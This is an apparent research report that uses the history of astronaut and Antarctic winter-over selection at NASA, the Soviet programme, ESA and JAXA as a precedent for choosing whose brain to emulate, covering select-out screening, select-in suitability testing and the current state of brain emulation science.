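# Astronaut and polar crew selection as a precedent for choosing minds to emulate

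## Why compare astronauts and polar crews with emulated minds?

For decades, space agencies and Antarctic programmes have chosen who may spend months in a space station or Antarctic base with a few colleagues, far from outside help. Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology that would model a particular person's brain on a computer in enough detail for the model to think and act as that person would. Nobody has emulated a human brain, but anyone who learned to do so would have to choose whose brain to emulate, and crew selection is a possible precedent for that choice.

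### Two isolated places

Psychologists call a space station or a polar base in winter an isolated, confined and extreme environment because its crew is cut off from other people, lives in a cramped space, and faces danger outside.

The International Space Station has usually housed seven people since 2020, according to Michigan Public's *After a medical evacuation from space, NASA's Crew-11 returns to Earth* (2026). A standard stay lasts about six months, but the four astronauts whose replacements arrived in October 2026 had spent 237 days in orbit, according to CBS News' *SpaceX launches crew to space station* (2026), and the crew in ABC News' *US-Russian crew arrives at the International Space Station for 8-month mission* (2026) was scheduled to stay eight months.

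According to Picano and Holland (2024), in *Behavioral health and Performance*, NASA gives astronauts a private family video call every week, further video calls whenever they like, and an internet phone that can dial any number but cannot receive calls. Every two weeks, each crew member also talks privately by video with a psychiatrist or psychologist, usually for 15 to 20 minutes, about sleep, workload, mood and relations with the rest of the crew. Each also takes a short computer test of mental functions once a month. People on the ground therefore know a good deal about how each astronaut is doing.

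An astronaut can leave the space station early, but everyone who shares their capsule has to leave too. In January 2026 NASA cut a mission short for medical reasons for the first time. One of four people who had arrived together in a SpaceX capsule had a serious but stable condition, which NASA has not named. The capsule was the only way home for all four, so they all left about a month ahead of schedule and splashed down six days after the decision. The three people who stayed to run the station did less maintenance and fewer experiments.

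The South Pole in winter is harder to leave. The US National Science Foundation says its Amundsen–Scott South Pole Station holds up to 150 people in summer and up to 42 in winter. Supplies arrive only between November and mid-February, and for the other nine months the people who stay, known as winter-overs, are almost completely isolated. NOAA (2018), the US agency for oceans and weather, which has an observatory there, attributes this to the cold, in which many aircraft systems will not work, and to the distance to the next occupied outpost, which is nearly 800 miles away. EarthDate's *south pole sleepover* points out that this puts winter-overs farther from civilization than the crew of the space station. Satellite links carry messages home, but normally no replacement, visitor or parcel gets in, so someone who falls out with a colleague in March will probably still be sharing meals with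 them in October.

Other Antarctic stations are less cut off. The Antarctic Sun, the US programme's newspaper, reported in an earlier season that McMurdo Station, on the coast, would get five winter flights about a month apart, while the 48 people wintering at the Pole expected none until November.

### Select-out and select-in

Choosing people for such places involves both selecting out, which means rejecting candidates who have a disqualifying disorder or risk factor, and selecting in, which means choosing the healthy candidates whose traits and skills best suit the mission. *Screening for Psychopathology Versus Selecting for Suitability*, by Holland, Galarza and colleagues, describes US astronaut selection as having a phase for each, with immediate disqualification for anyone who falls short of the psychiatric baseline.

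NASA used both select-out and select-in methods when it picked its 2017 class. For select-out, psychiatrists interviewed each finalist and either made a diagnosis or did not, using standard diagnostic criteria. *Behavioral Components of NASA's 2017 Astronaut Selection* (Beven, Holland and colleagues, 2018) puts the historical rate of disqualification at this step at 2%. For select-in, assessors rated the same finalists on several competencies, including small group living, which Picano and Holland divide into consideration for others and orderliness. A finalist with no diagnosis who leaves a mess and ignores the people around them would pass the psychiatric interview but score poorly on small group living.

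For many years, psychological selection of astronauts consisted only of psychiatric screening (Holland, 2000). The select-in phase was added later because, as Picano and Holland argue, a person with no disorder can still pose an unacceptable risk to the crew's cohesion, to flight safety or to the mission. Only one applicant in fifty fails the psychiatric step, so nearly all the choosing has to happen elsewhere. An emulation project that screened its volunteers only for psychiatric disorders would also miss people who are healthy but unsuitable.

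### What an emulation would be

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), the most thorough recent survey of the field, distinguishes emulation from simulation. An emulation matches a brain's outputs by reproducing the internal processes that cause them, at some chosen level of biological detail, while a simulation matches the outputs without necessarily reproducing those processes.

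Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make something up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. This difference matters a great deal for selection, because evidence about how a person behaves under strain is evidence about their emulation only if the emulation works the way the person does. A good imitation might match the person in every ordinary conversation and then behave differently in the first month of isolation, because it had no data from such conditions to imitate.

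In this report, the template is the person whose brain supplies the data for an emulation. A copy is another running instance of the same emulation. Because an emulation would be software, its operators could make as many copies as their computers could hold. Speed-up is the ratio of the time an emulation experiences to the time that passes outside. At a speed-up of 100, an emulation would live through more than six months in a weekend.

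Much of the appeal of emulating minds is that they could be run faster. In the dialogue *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, the hope is to emulate people who work on AI safety and run them faster, instead of trying to make them more productive at ordinary speed. The participants include Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, and the researcher Lisa Thiergart.

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers making an emulation would first record a living person's brain activity. They would then map the brain's wiring, which at present means fixing the brain chemically after death, slicing it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, photographing each section and tracing every neuron through the stack. Finally, they would build a model consistent with both the recordings and the map. With this method, the person being emulated would be dead before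 the emulation ran, so nobody could ask them further questions.

### How far the science has come

A connectome is a map of every connection between neurons. The table lists the largest connectomes that Zanichelli and colleagues give for five commonly studied species.

| Species | Largest map at the level of single connections |
|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | Whole nervous system, about ten times over |
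| Fruit fly (adult) | Whole female brain; whole male central nervous system |
| Zebrafish (larva) | Whole brain imaged; tracing and correction still under way |
| Mouse | 1 cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 120,000 neurons |
| Human | About 1 cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, 0.00007% of the brain |

Researchers had fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells in the human sample. The images for an entire human brain would fill between 2 and 2.8 billion terabytes. The cost per neuron has fallen fast, from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to around $100 in recent zebrafish work, but a human brain has tens of billions of neurons.

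Recording neural activity is further behind than mapping brains, and progress will be harder. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing each neuron. The closest attempts cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's nervous system. Zanichelli and colleagues expect such recordings to remain extremely challenging in mammals for the foreseeable future, because living brains impose physical limits that preserved ones do not. They propose learning how structure determines activity in small animals, then inferring the activity of larger brains from their maps, but no one yet knows whether that inference can work. Some groups have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain on large computer clusters, but these use much simplified neurons and, without a human connectome, cannot model any particular person.

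The most striking recent result came in March 2026, when the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a model of a fruit fly's brain controlling a simulated body. The model has 139,255 neurons and about fifty million connections, and it made the body walk, turn and groom its antennae without playing back recorded movement. But it cannot form a memory because it has no rules for changing its connections, as Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) explains. Mapping has also advanced. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes the complete brain of a male fly, and Nexithon Technologies gives a count of 166,700 neurons for the map of the male central nervous system that appeared in September 2026.

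The missing memory matters for this comparison because people who select crews want to know whether someone will grow resentful, lose interest in the work, or settle in over months of confinement. That question does not apply to a model that cannot change.

Work on humans is still at the planning stage. A Stanford group intends to build what it calls a digital twin of the human brain by training a model on data that scientists have yet to collect, over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about the project's usefulness and feasibility. Even if the project succeeds, reproducing recordings would not by itself make the model an emulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense. The choice of a human template is therefore hypothetical, and may remain so for a long time.

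### The comparison, and an earlier use of it

A space agency chooses a few people in advance for conditions it can only partly imitate on the ground, and it has few ways to correct a bad choice once they have gone. An emulation project would be in a similar position. Nobody could rehearse being an emulation, and with a large speed-up, an emulation could sink into despair or change its mind about the whole enterprise over a single weekend. Copying would raise the stakes further, because every copy of a badly chosen template would start with the same faults, whereas a crew of seven with one badly chosen astronaut still has six different people.

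Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, drew on astronauts explicitly. They asked whose brain should be "uploaded" first (uploading is another word for emulation), and looked for guidance in how people have filled other unprecedented or powerful roles: US presidents and Supreme Court justices, the UN secretary-general, the first donors to the Human Genome Project, the first patients to receive animal tissue. NASA's choice of crews for Mercury, Gemini and the early Apollo flights was one of their models. They took three things from it:

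- Candidates should be volunteers, with informed consent from every one.
- There should be a training period. NASA used about a year of instruction to make sure its astronauts knew the spacecraft; an emulation project could use the time to get to know the candidates, and to give them a chance to withdraw before it was too late.
- There should be age limits. NASA's maximum was 34, to get a long career out of each astronaut. Feygin and colleagues suggest 21 to 65, the upper figure coming from the rules for pilots.

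Their full procedure has both a select-out and a select-in side, though they do not use those terms. It would exclude anyone with a significant brain injury, dementia, a conviction for a violent crime or certain diagnoses, including schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and antisocial personality disorder. Among the rest, it would favour compassion, a hopeful view of humanity and social skills. In the last stage, the remaining candidates would live with the research team for as long as the budget allowed, so that the researchers could see what they are really like instead of relying on their application forms.

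This is a sensible list, but it rests on little evidence. Feygin and colleagues take their account of NASA's methods from a 1965 article, written when the job was to fly a new kind of aircraft for a short time, and they do not ask whether those methods predicted how anyone behaved. They worry most about a malevolent emulation with great power, barely discuss isolation, and do not mention polar crews. They also assume that an emulation would begin with its template's personality intact, a question that Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately leave aside. Bringing in winter-overs, long space missions and the later histories of people who passed selection goes well beyond their paper, and the inference from those cases to emulations is new and needs its own justification.

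The comparison may not hold. It depends on whether selection works for crews, and on whether crews and emulated minds face similar enough conditions for its lessons to carry over.

A good record in orbit is not enough to show that selection works. Picano and Holland call selection the most important protection against behavioural trouble in space, but the astronauts who pass it also get training in living with others, see a psychologist every fortnight and have a weekly call with their families. If a crew gets through six months without serious trouble, the cause may be the selection or any of this support, or serious trouble may be rare among healthy, accomplished adults anyway. An emulation project that copied the selection but not the support might therefore leave out what prevented trouble among astronauts.

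An astronaut has a body, a return date and a family who will recognise the person who comes back. An emulation might have none of these. But operators could pause an emulation, examine it and restart it from an earlier saved state, which no flight director can do with an astronaut. The idea that outsiders could do little to correct a mistake is therefore most plausible when emulations run much faster than people, there are many copies, and nobody pauses them often enough to examine them.

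## How did space agencies move from screening out illness to choosing for suitability?

NASA began by screening candidates for mental illness because its psychiatrists expected to find it. Nobody had been to space when the agency started choosing men for Project Mercury, its first programme of crewed flights. Some researchers in the 1950s thought that only suicidal people would volunteer, and that the trip would overwhelm even a healthy mind. Mind Hacks' *The rise and fall of space madness* (2011) quotes two Air Force psychiatrists who examined the first candidates and wrote that one might expect "strong intimations of psychopathology" in anyone who volunteered.

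Psychiatrists disagreed about what would cause the trouble. George Ruff, an Air Force captain, pointed to the chance that a fault or mistake would kill the astronaut within seconds, and to the astronaut's "infantile fantasies". Eugene Brody thought separation from the Earth would distress astronauts as separation from their mothers distresses small children, according to Mind Hacks' *It came from inner space* (2008).

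Ruff and his colleague Edwin Levy were more hopeful in *Psychiatric Research in Space Medicine* (1959). They accepted that laboratories could not reproduce many of the stresses of space flight, so they reasoned from similar hazards that people had already overcome on Earth. They concluded that a carefully selected and trained crew would face nothing intolerable. They thought the best qualification was "a sound ego", which in the psychoanalytic language of the time meant roughly a firm hold on reality and on one's own impulses.

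### Project Mercury

NASA first planned to ask industry and the armed services for 150 nominees, test 36 of them, train 12 for nine months and select six, according to *Project Astronaut?*. President Eisenhower then decided that the services could supply the pilots, which greatly simplified the search. NASA's *Project Mercury Overview* describes how a selection committee of engineers, flight surgeons, psychologists and psychiatrists, including Ruff and Levy, narrowed 508 service records to seven men in about three months.

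| Stage, early 1959 | Method | Men remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Service records | Check against minimum standards | 110 of 508 |
| Washington | Written tests, technical and psychiatric interviews, medical history | 36 of the 69 who came |
| Lovelace Clinic, Albuquerque | About a week of medical examinations | 31 of the 32 who agreed to go |
| Wright Air Development Center, Dayton | A week of stress trials, psychiatric interviews and psychological tests | 18 with no medical reservations |
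| Final choice | Technical qualifications and experience | 7 |

Chance played a part early on. The committee split the 110 qualified men arbitrarily into three groups, and so many in the first two volunteered that it never invited the third. About forty qualified pilots therefore had no opportunity to apply.

Most of the psychological assessment took place at Dayton. The candidates sat through heat, noise, vibration and acceleration, put their feet in ice water, and blew up balloons until they were exhausted. Robert Voas, one of the committee's psychologists, explained that doctors at Albuquerque had already checked whether the men were healthy, and the Dayton tests were meant to show whether they could respond well to the kinds of stress a mission would bring. Two psychologists lived with the candidates all week. The men had repeated psychiatric interviews and took 13 tests of personality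 and motivation, plus about a dozen more of intellect and special aptitudes. In one test, each man wrote twenty answers to the question "Who am I?" and ranked them by importance. In another, he named the member of his small group he liked best, the one he would take on a two-man mission, and the one he would send in his place.

These last questions are about suitability, and NASA put them to men who would each fly alone. So the agency gathered select-in information from the start, as well as looking for illness, but it made little use of that information in choosing the men. The tests were largely research into what astronauts were like. Charles Donlan, the engineer who led the committee, said that the doctors and psychologists had done their best to grade the men but that too few had dropped out. So Donlan, North (an engineer and test pilot) and one of the flight surgeons chose among the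 last 18 mainly on technical grounds, looking for men who would complement one another. They could not get down to six, and Robert Gilruth, the head of the project, settled on seven.

Ruff went on testing the seven with the psychologist Sheldon Korchin for more than three years. They concluded that the astronauts were individualists with strong egos, largely free of self-doubt, who performed best when the stress was greatest, according to Realtime1960s' *Psychiatrist NASA astronauts largely free of self doubt* (1962). This description may simply fit successful test pilots, since NASA had considered only military test pilots. We can't conclude from it that astronauts need these traits, because nobody sent men with more self-doubt into orbit for comparison.

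### From thirty hours to two

In 1959 the psychiatric evaluation of an astronaut candidate took thirty hours and included a study of his performance under stress. By 1987 it was a two-hour interview in which each examiner decided what to ask (Santy, Faulk and Holland, 1991, *Psychiatric diagnoses in a group of astronaut applicants*). One examiner might have asked only about drinking and marriage and another only about childhood, and NASA would have had no good way to compare the applicants they saw.

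The experience of Mercury probably explains much of the decline. Thirty hours of examination per man had found few faults and had not determined who was selected, and the predicted breakdowns did not happen. Most American flights over the following decades lasted days, or at most a couple of weeks. An agency with plenty of healthy applicants and short missions had little reason to conduct long examinations. The three Skylab crews of 1973 and 1974 were among the exceptions, and people did recognize that longer missions would be different. At the end of the 1970s, Akins's *Issues in Selection and Training for Long Duration Space Flight* listed crew selection and training among the leading problems that nobody had yet dealt with adequately.

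Accounts differ on what the evaluations covered in these years. Santy and colleagues describe examiners applying both select-out and select-in criteria, whereas Holland recalled only psychiatric screening. Both could be right, because examiners who were free to ask anything could form an opinion about whether somebody would get along with others in a small cabin, but without a common standard that opinion would have had little effect on selection.

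Santy, a psychiatrist, and her colleagues tried to make select-out screening more rigorous. They wrote a semi-structured interview, in which the examiner asks everyone about the same topics but may follow up on their answers. They used it to check for any present or past disorder in the third edition of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, the American handbook of psychiatric diagnosis. They interviewed 117 applicants during the medical evaluation for one round of astronaut selection, and nine (7.7%) met the criteria for a diagnosis.

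Some of the nine diagnoses belonged to the handbook's first axis, which covers conditions such as depression and anxiety, and some to its second, which includes personality disorders. The count also included "V-codes", which the handbook uses for problems that may need attention but are not disorders, such as trouble in a marriage. This may partly explain why 7.7% is so much higher than the 2% of finalists whom NASA's psychiatric step has historically disqualified. The sample is also small, with nine cases in 117, so the underlying rate among such applicants could plausibly be from about 4% to 14%.

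Even so, this was an improvement on letting each examiner decide. NASA now had an estimate of how common diagnosable conditions are among the people it screens, based on an interview that others could repeat. But that estimate cannot show whether the nine would have coped any worse in orbit than the other 108.

### Long missions and a different list of skills

Santy and colleagues linked their work to plans for Space Station Freedom, the American project that later became the International Space Station, and to possible missions to the Moon and Mars. They argued that longer missions would make it more important to have reliable, valid and fair select-out and select-in procedures (reprinted in Dalitsch, 2016, *This Month in Aerospace Medicine History*).

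NASA's first long run of months-long missions began in the mid-1990s, when its astronauts started living on Mir, the Russian space station. Their psychological preparation consisted of a briefing on the problems they might face and what had helped other people. Returning astronauts said this was not enough for months in a confined space with people from other cultures, according to Hysong, Galarza and Holland in *A Review of Training Methods and Instructional Techniques*.

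So NASA needed to know what a long mission demands of a person. Galarza and Holland (1999), in *Critical Astronaut Proficiencies Required for Long-Duration Space Flight*, tried to find out through a job analysis, a systematic study of what a job requires. The project team drew on the research literature and debriefings with astronauts and support staff to write a questionnaire. It listed 47 non-technical skills and qualities, with examples of the behaviour that would show each, and 42 working conditions and demands. Twenty American, Russian and European astronauts, cosmonauts and mission support experts filled it in, all of whom had either flown on a long mission or directly supported one. They rated how important each skill was for long missions and for short ones, and how important and likely each demand was.

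Five independent experts then sorted the 47 skills into ten groups. A factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items whose ratings rise and fall together, produced similar groups. The factor analysis is weak evidence by itself, because there were more than twice as many skills as raters. Hysong and colleagues give the resulting order of importance for each kind of mission.

| Group of skills | Rank for long missions | Rank for short missions |
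|---|---|---|
| Mental and emotional stability | 1 | 2 |
| Performance under stress | 2 | 1 |
| Group living | 3 | 7 |
| Teamwork | 4 | 4 |
| Coping with family separation | 5 | 6 |
| Motivation | 6 | 8 |
| Judgement and decision-making | 7 | 3 |
| Conscientiousness | 8 | 5 |
| Communication | 9 | 9 |
| Leadership | 10 | 10 |

Group living, which includes getting on with crewmates from other cultures, climbs from seventh to third, while judgement falls from third to seventh. The experts may still have considered judgement important on a long mission, since the ranks show only relative importance. Likewise, teamwork stays fourth on both lists, although Galarza and Holland report that some teamwork skills matter more on long missions.

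The demands that the experts considered most critical help explain the change. They include separation from family and friends, noise, lack of privacy, the amount of work and leisure, the mix of nationalities in the crew, dealings with mission control and the media, and the knowledge that many people will see one's mistakes. A two-week flight involves most of these too, but an astronaut can tolerate a crewmate's habits for that long.

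The study rests on twenty people's opinions, which nobody checked against how particular astronauts had behaved. Still, most of the raters' knowledge was first-hand, and the result is a useful warning for anyone drawing up criteria for an emulation. The same experts ranked group living seventh for two-week missions and third for missions of several months, so a list made for an emulation's short trial run could be badly wrong for one that will experience decades.

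NASA changed its selection tools to assess suitability. A companion paper, *Selecting Astronauts for Long-Duration Space Missions* (Galarza and Holland, 1999), describes upgraded psychological tests and a structured interview. It reports that scores on the personality tests and on biodata (questions about a person's life history) were related to ratings of the critical skills. But those ratings came from experts and interviewers, so the result shows that different methods of assessment give similar answers on the ground. That is weaker evidence than a relationship between test scores and later performance in orbit. A later section covers whether these traits predict performance.

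Hysong and colleagues argued that NASA should train astronauts for psychological fitness as well as select for it, while some people at the time favored selection alone. They assumed that half of all applicants would succeed on a long mission and that selection scores correlate with success at 0.3, about average for psychological tests. If NASA filled 20 places from 100 applicants, about two thirds of those it picked would succeed. They estimated that NASA would have to assess 2,000 people to raise that to 90% by selection alone. It would be far cheaper to choose people who were good enough and train them.

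Their estimate overstated how well selection works. In the standard model they used, taking the best 20 of 2,000 applicants gives a success rate of about 80%, and reaching 90% would require hundreds of thousands of applicants. With a test this weak, being choosier soon stops helping much. The same arithmetic would apply to an emulation project searching a very large pool of volunteers for one exceptionally suitable template.

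### Isolation chambers and group tests in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union chose its first cosmonauts in secret, a year after NASA introduced the Mercury astronauts to the press. Air & Space Magazine puts the pool at almost 3,500 military pilots. According to NASA's *60 Years Ago*, a Moscow hospital examined 154 of them and passed 29, and the selection committee took the best 20. The hospital rejected about four out of five, whereas the Lovelace Clinic had rejected one man in 32.

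Examinations of the twenty continued after they were chosen. The Soviet Air Force's *Report of the Results of the Examinations held with Cosmonaut Students* (1961) covers the six men in line for the first flights, who had by then trained for ten months. Each had been tested in a centrifuge, a vibration chamber and a heat chamber at 70°C, and had spent up to 10 to 15 days isolated from outside stimuli. The isolation was longer than the Mercury candidates' entire stay at Dayton, and much closer to a direct test of solitude.

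The chamber test was also dangerous. The Moscow city website, mos.ru, describes ten days in a chamber with barely enough room to change position and more oxygen in the air than usual. Valentin Bondarenko, one of the twenty, died in March 1961 after the chamber caught fire. He had completed the test and was getting ready to come out.

Passing the isolation test did not guarantee good conduct. Ten days alone in a chamber may show how a man bears solitude, but it gives him few opportunities to break rules. The examiners marked all six men "excellent" and ranked Grigori Nelyubov third for the first flight, behind Yuri Gagarin and Gherman Titov. In 1963 the programme's managers dismissed Nelyubov for disciplinary reasons, and they dismissed three others from the original twenty on the same grounds in 1962 and 1963.

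Gurovskiĭ and Novikov (1981), in *Psychophysiological selection*, trace Soviet selection from neurological and psychiatric examinations of pilots, through laboratory measurements and simulated flights, to personality tests, which became necessary when engineers and scientists began to fly as well. By 1981 selectors also considered a candidate's biological rhythms and ability to control his emotional and bodily reactions, and they had methods for choosing whole groups. The Soviet Union had been sending crews to space stations since the 1970s, so it had to deal with the problems of living together for months well before NASA did on Mir.

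The homeostat tests how well a group works together. In the version that cosmonauts used on the International Space Station in 2025, each person has a tablet showing an arrow, and the crew has three minutes to align all the arrows. Each person's actions also move the others' arrows. They cannot see each other's screens or talk, as www1.ru's *Российские космонавты на МКС провели уникальный тест по удалённому взаимодействию* (2025) explains, and they do four runs. Someone who keeps overcorrecting will throw off everyone else's arrow, and if they all wait for someone else to move, nothing happens. The score is therefore for the group, and the same person might do well with one set of partners and badly with another.

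Novikov, Bystritskaya and colleagues (1993), in *HOMEOSTAT*, used the homeostat on the crew of a 1992 European Space Agency isolation study. They judged that it could show how effectively the crew was interacting while the isolation was still going on, but they were assessing a test they had run themselves, on a single crew. The homeostat is now part of a space station experiment, due to last until 2029, that tracks how crew relations change and aims to improve psychological support, so researchers are still working out what the scores mean.

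An emulation project would face a more basic difficulty, because a group test requires the group's members to be present. If the group will consist of several copies of one person, the project can't test them together until it has chosen and emulated that person.

### The arrest of Lisa Nowak

On 5 February 2007, police in Orlando, Florida, arrested Lisa Nowak, a serving astronaut who had flown on the space shuttle the previous summer. The charges included attempted kidnapping and battery. NASA's Johnson Space Center, where the astronauts are based, reviewed its own practices and concluded that what happened could not have been predicted or changed, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Astronaut Corps* (2010). SpaceNews quotes the review as saying that the flight surgeons for her mission had noticed nothing worrying before, during or after it, and that her medical and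 behavioural records showed no sign of a problem.

Clean records offer little reassurance, because NASA mostly did not check astronauts for problems after selecting them. NASA's Administrator had also ordered a wider review by eight specialists from other federal bodies, most of them physicians. The NASA Astronaut Health Care System Review Committee's *Report to the Administrator* (2007) found that after people became astronaut candidates, NASA never evaluated them psychologically again unless it assigned them to a long mission. NASA did not routinely check for depression, anxiety, drinking or trouble at home. Supervisors often went years without completing performance appraisals, partly because the chief of the Astronaut Office was supposed to write more than a hundred of them a year.

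NASA also could not count on astronauts to report their own problems, because flights were scarce and astronauts believed that a medical or behavioural problem could cost them one. No one the committee interviewed knew of any astronaut who had sought behavioural health care for themselves. Astronauts and staff feared that colleagues would shun them for reporting a problem, whether their own or someone else's, and several senior flight surgeons said that managers had ignored their advice. The committee spoke to only 14 astronauts and five family members, all volunteers, though it found their accounts remarkably consistent. In one of its most publicised findings, interviewees described two astronauts who flew after heavy drinking, but NASA's safety office investigated and found no evidence that any astronaut had been impaired by alcohol around launch.

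The committee also found that NASA gave astronaut applicants psychological tests meant to identify those who would adapt best to space, but used the results "rarely and inconsistently". The committee could not obtain the criteria or the norms for scoring them. This was eight years after Galarza and Holland had described the upgraded tools. NASA's psychology papers had therefore moved further from screening out illness to choosing for suitability than its selection board's decisions had. Donlan's committee had done much the same in 1959, collecting a great deal of psychological information and then choosing on other grounds.

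NASA had asked the committee whether regular testing could predict an "act of passion". The committee answered that neither screening at selection nor repeated evaluation could do that, but that evaluation could pick out people at increased risk early enough for someone to help them. It recommended that NASA:

- add a behavioural health evaluation to every astronaut's annual physical, whether or not the astronaut had a mission, using recognised screening questionnaires for common problems;
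- give each astronaut a small, stable team of flight surgeons, because a doctor who knows a patient over time is more likely to notice a change;
- appoint senior astronauts as long-term supervisors and have them write full evaluations twice a year;
- set up a council, on a Navy model, where people who saw an astronaut in different settings could share their concerns;
- write and enforce a code of conduct.

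The thinking behind this dates back at least to *A Psychiatric "Back-Up" System for Selection of Space Crews*, written when longer missions were first expected. The paper called psychiatric selection imperfect and proposed that psychiatrists monitor crews throughout their training, mostly through the flight surgeons and with as little direct contact as possible.

Both proposals treat selection as the beginning of assessment, and this carries over to emulations fairly directly. A person who is suitable on the day of the scan may not stay so, and that day's results become less useful the longer the emulation runs. Examinations would have to be more frequent, however. At a speed-up of 100, an emulation that needed a check after each year of its own experience would need one about every four days.

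The Inspector General found in 2010 that NASA had acted on most of the recommendations. Guidance issued in March 2009 called for every astronaut to have a yearly behavioural evaluation and for a psychiatrist to decide whether they were fit for flying status. NASA had also included psychologists in the selection interviews and final deliberations, and had used psychological test results in choosing the nine candidates it hired in May 2009. Officials said they could not yet tell whether the results had helped, because a newly hired candidate can take up to eight years to return from a first long mission.

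## How do space agencies choose astronauts and form crews today?

The very few applicants who get far enough in astronaut selection today take personality tests, solve problems with strangers while psychologists watch, and answer questions about their lives for hours. NASA (2025) picked ten people from more than 8,000 applicants for its 2025 class. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2022) picked 17 from more than 22,500, five as astronaut candidates and twelve for a reserve. Japan's space agency (JAXA, 2023) picked two from 4,127.

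JAXA may soon recruit more astronauts. Japan's science minister announced in 2020 that the country would recruit about once every five years, according to JAXA's *2021年度 宇宙飛行士候補者の募集について* (2021). With retirement at 60, only two of the seven astronauts JAXA had at the time would remain by 2030.

### Who reaches the psychologists

The table includes NASA's 2017 round because Beven and colleagues give more detailed numbers for it than NASA has given for 2025. The 2025 figure of 120 comes from KBR's *HHPC Teams Join Forces to Execute the Selection Process for the Next* (2025), in which a NASA contractor describes testing 24 people a week for five weeks.

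| | NASA 2017 | NASA 2025 | ESA 2022 | JAXA 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 18,357 | Over 8,000 | 22,523 | 4,127 |
| Reached the first psychological or aptitude tests | 120 | About 120 | 1,361 | At most 2,266 |
| Reached the last stage | 50 | – | Just over 50 | 10 |
| Chosen | 12 | 10 | 17 | 2 |

In 2017, 11,886 of NASA's applicants met the basic requirements, and NASA rated 439 of them highly qualified. Fewer than one applicant in 150 took a psychological test. NASA rejected the rest based on their education, experience and other achievements mentioned in their applications, so the psychologists were choosing among people whose careers had already set them apart. A cook who had thrived through three Antarctic winters but had no degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics would not have reached the psychological tests.

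ESA tests people earlier, and invited 1,361 applicants, about one in seventeen, to a full day of psychological performance testing. More than half of JAXA's applicants passed the document screening, but they then had to pass an English exam before taking the aptitude test.

### What the stages measure

The first day of testing covers mental abilities, technical knowledge, motor coordination and personality, according to ESA's *Astronaut selection*. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) ran the tests in Hamburg. Its psychologist Viktor Oubaid explains in DLR's *Finding the right candidates using psychology* that applicants must reach a minimum level in every area, so excellent mental arithmetic cannot make up for a poor memory. All applicants get practice material beforehand, which should reduce the advantage of having seen such tests before.

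Space Daily's *ESA astronaut selection in the final stages* (2022) reports that just over 400 people went on to a psychological assessment in Cologne, although DLR says it recommended "a good 300". Psychologists watched how the candidates shared information, planned and made decisions in a group, and interviewed them about their motives and lives. Oubaid was looking for people without extreme personalities. He expects a strong introvert to lose concentration after months of noise and company, and a strong extrovert to talk too much and avoid work that must be done alone. Proespacio reports that medical tests then cut the group to a little over 50.

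JAXA relies more on written exams. Its guide for applicants, *2021年度 宇宙飛行士候補者 募集要項* (2021), lists exams in general knowledge and in science and engineering, an essay and an aptitude test. This stage cut the field from 2,266 candidates to 205. About two days of medical checks, presentations and tests of personal qualities and operational skill cut it to 50, and a week of further medical checks and interviews cut it to ten.

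The ten finalists then had about three weeks of tests, followed by more interviews. Some of the tests took place on 400 square metres of imitation lunar surface. According to Tarumi (2023), in *Japan's Space Agency Unveils Moonscape Venue for Astronauts' Final Exam*, the finalists worked in three teams that each built a rover and drove it by remote control, and they also went on a "moonwalk" in protective suits and described it in English.

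In its previous round, JAXA kept its finalists in an isolation chamber for a week, while psychiatrists, psychologists and managers watched through five cameras, according to Roach's *Packing for Mars*. Irritation is much harder to hide during a week of shared meals than during a two-hour exercise. The guide for the latest round does not mention an isolation stay, though the tests of personal qualities could have included one. Even a week is short compared with a six-month mission, and the finalists knew they were being assessed throughout for a job they badly wanted.

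NASA has no such stay, but it assesses the same qualities in several ways. In 2017, its 120 semi-finalists took about six hours of tests of personality, mental ability and judgement in hypothetical situations. The 50 finalists returned in groups of ten. Each finalist did individual tasks under time pressure, a team simulation with a very high mental workload, and another team exercise. They then rated the other finalists.

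Each finalist also had a three-and-a-half-hour interview with a psychologist and a psychiatrist together. In 2017 every interview covered the same competencies and the main psychiatric diagnoses, whereas in 1987 a NASA examiner could ask whatever he liked. Three NASA specialists also moved between rooms in 2017 to check that the interviewers applied the same standard. All the examiners then discussed each finalist and agreed on a diagnosis, if any, and a suitability rating.

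The diagnosis went to NASA's medical board and the suitability rating to its selection board, which was free to use or ignore the rating. Beven and colleagues' advice for future rounds includes accepting that the board makes the final decision. So we cannot infer from the quality of the assessment how much it influenced the choice. The same problem applies to NASA's rounds in 1959 and before 2007.

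NASA made some changes to astronaut selection in 2025. It held psychological and psychiatric interviews in the first round, whereas in 2017 only finalists had diagnostic assessments. Finalists did individual exercises in mock-ups of the space station and team exercises outdoors in a rock yard. Fitness specialists also led group workouts meant to test individual and team performance. KBR reports that astronauts on the selection board found it useful to see applicants pushed to exhaustion. NASA's doctors had pushed the Mercury candidates in a similar way at Dayton, but the 2025 applicants worked out together, so the board could also see how they treated one another.

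### How expert opinion becomes a selection criterion

In 2017 NASA's assessors looked for self-regulation, resilience, teamwork, small-group living, operational problem solving, and the ability to lead and to follow. These criteria came from a 2014 job analysis. Its predecessor in the 1990s had ranked group living higher for long missions. Barrett, Holland and Vessey describe the method in *Identifying the "Right Stuff"*.

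The researchers began with four kinds of mission, from six months on the space station to as long as three years in deep space. A panel of veteran astronauts listed what a person would need to succeed on each, and the researchers grouped the answers into a draft list of competencies. They then interviewed 26 experts for about an hour and a half each: 21 astronauts who had flown on the space station, two who had flown on the shuttle, and three behavioural health specialists. They ended up with 18 competencies, each with descriptions of the behaviour that would show it.

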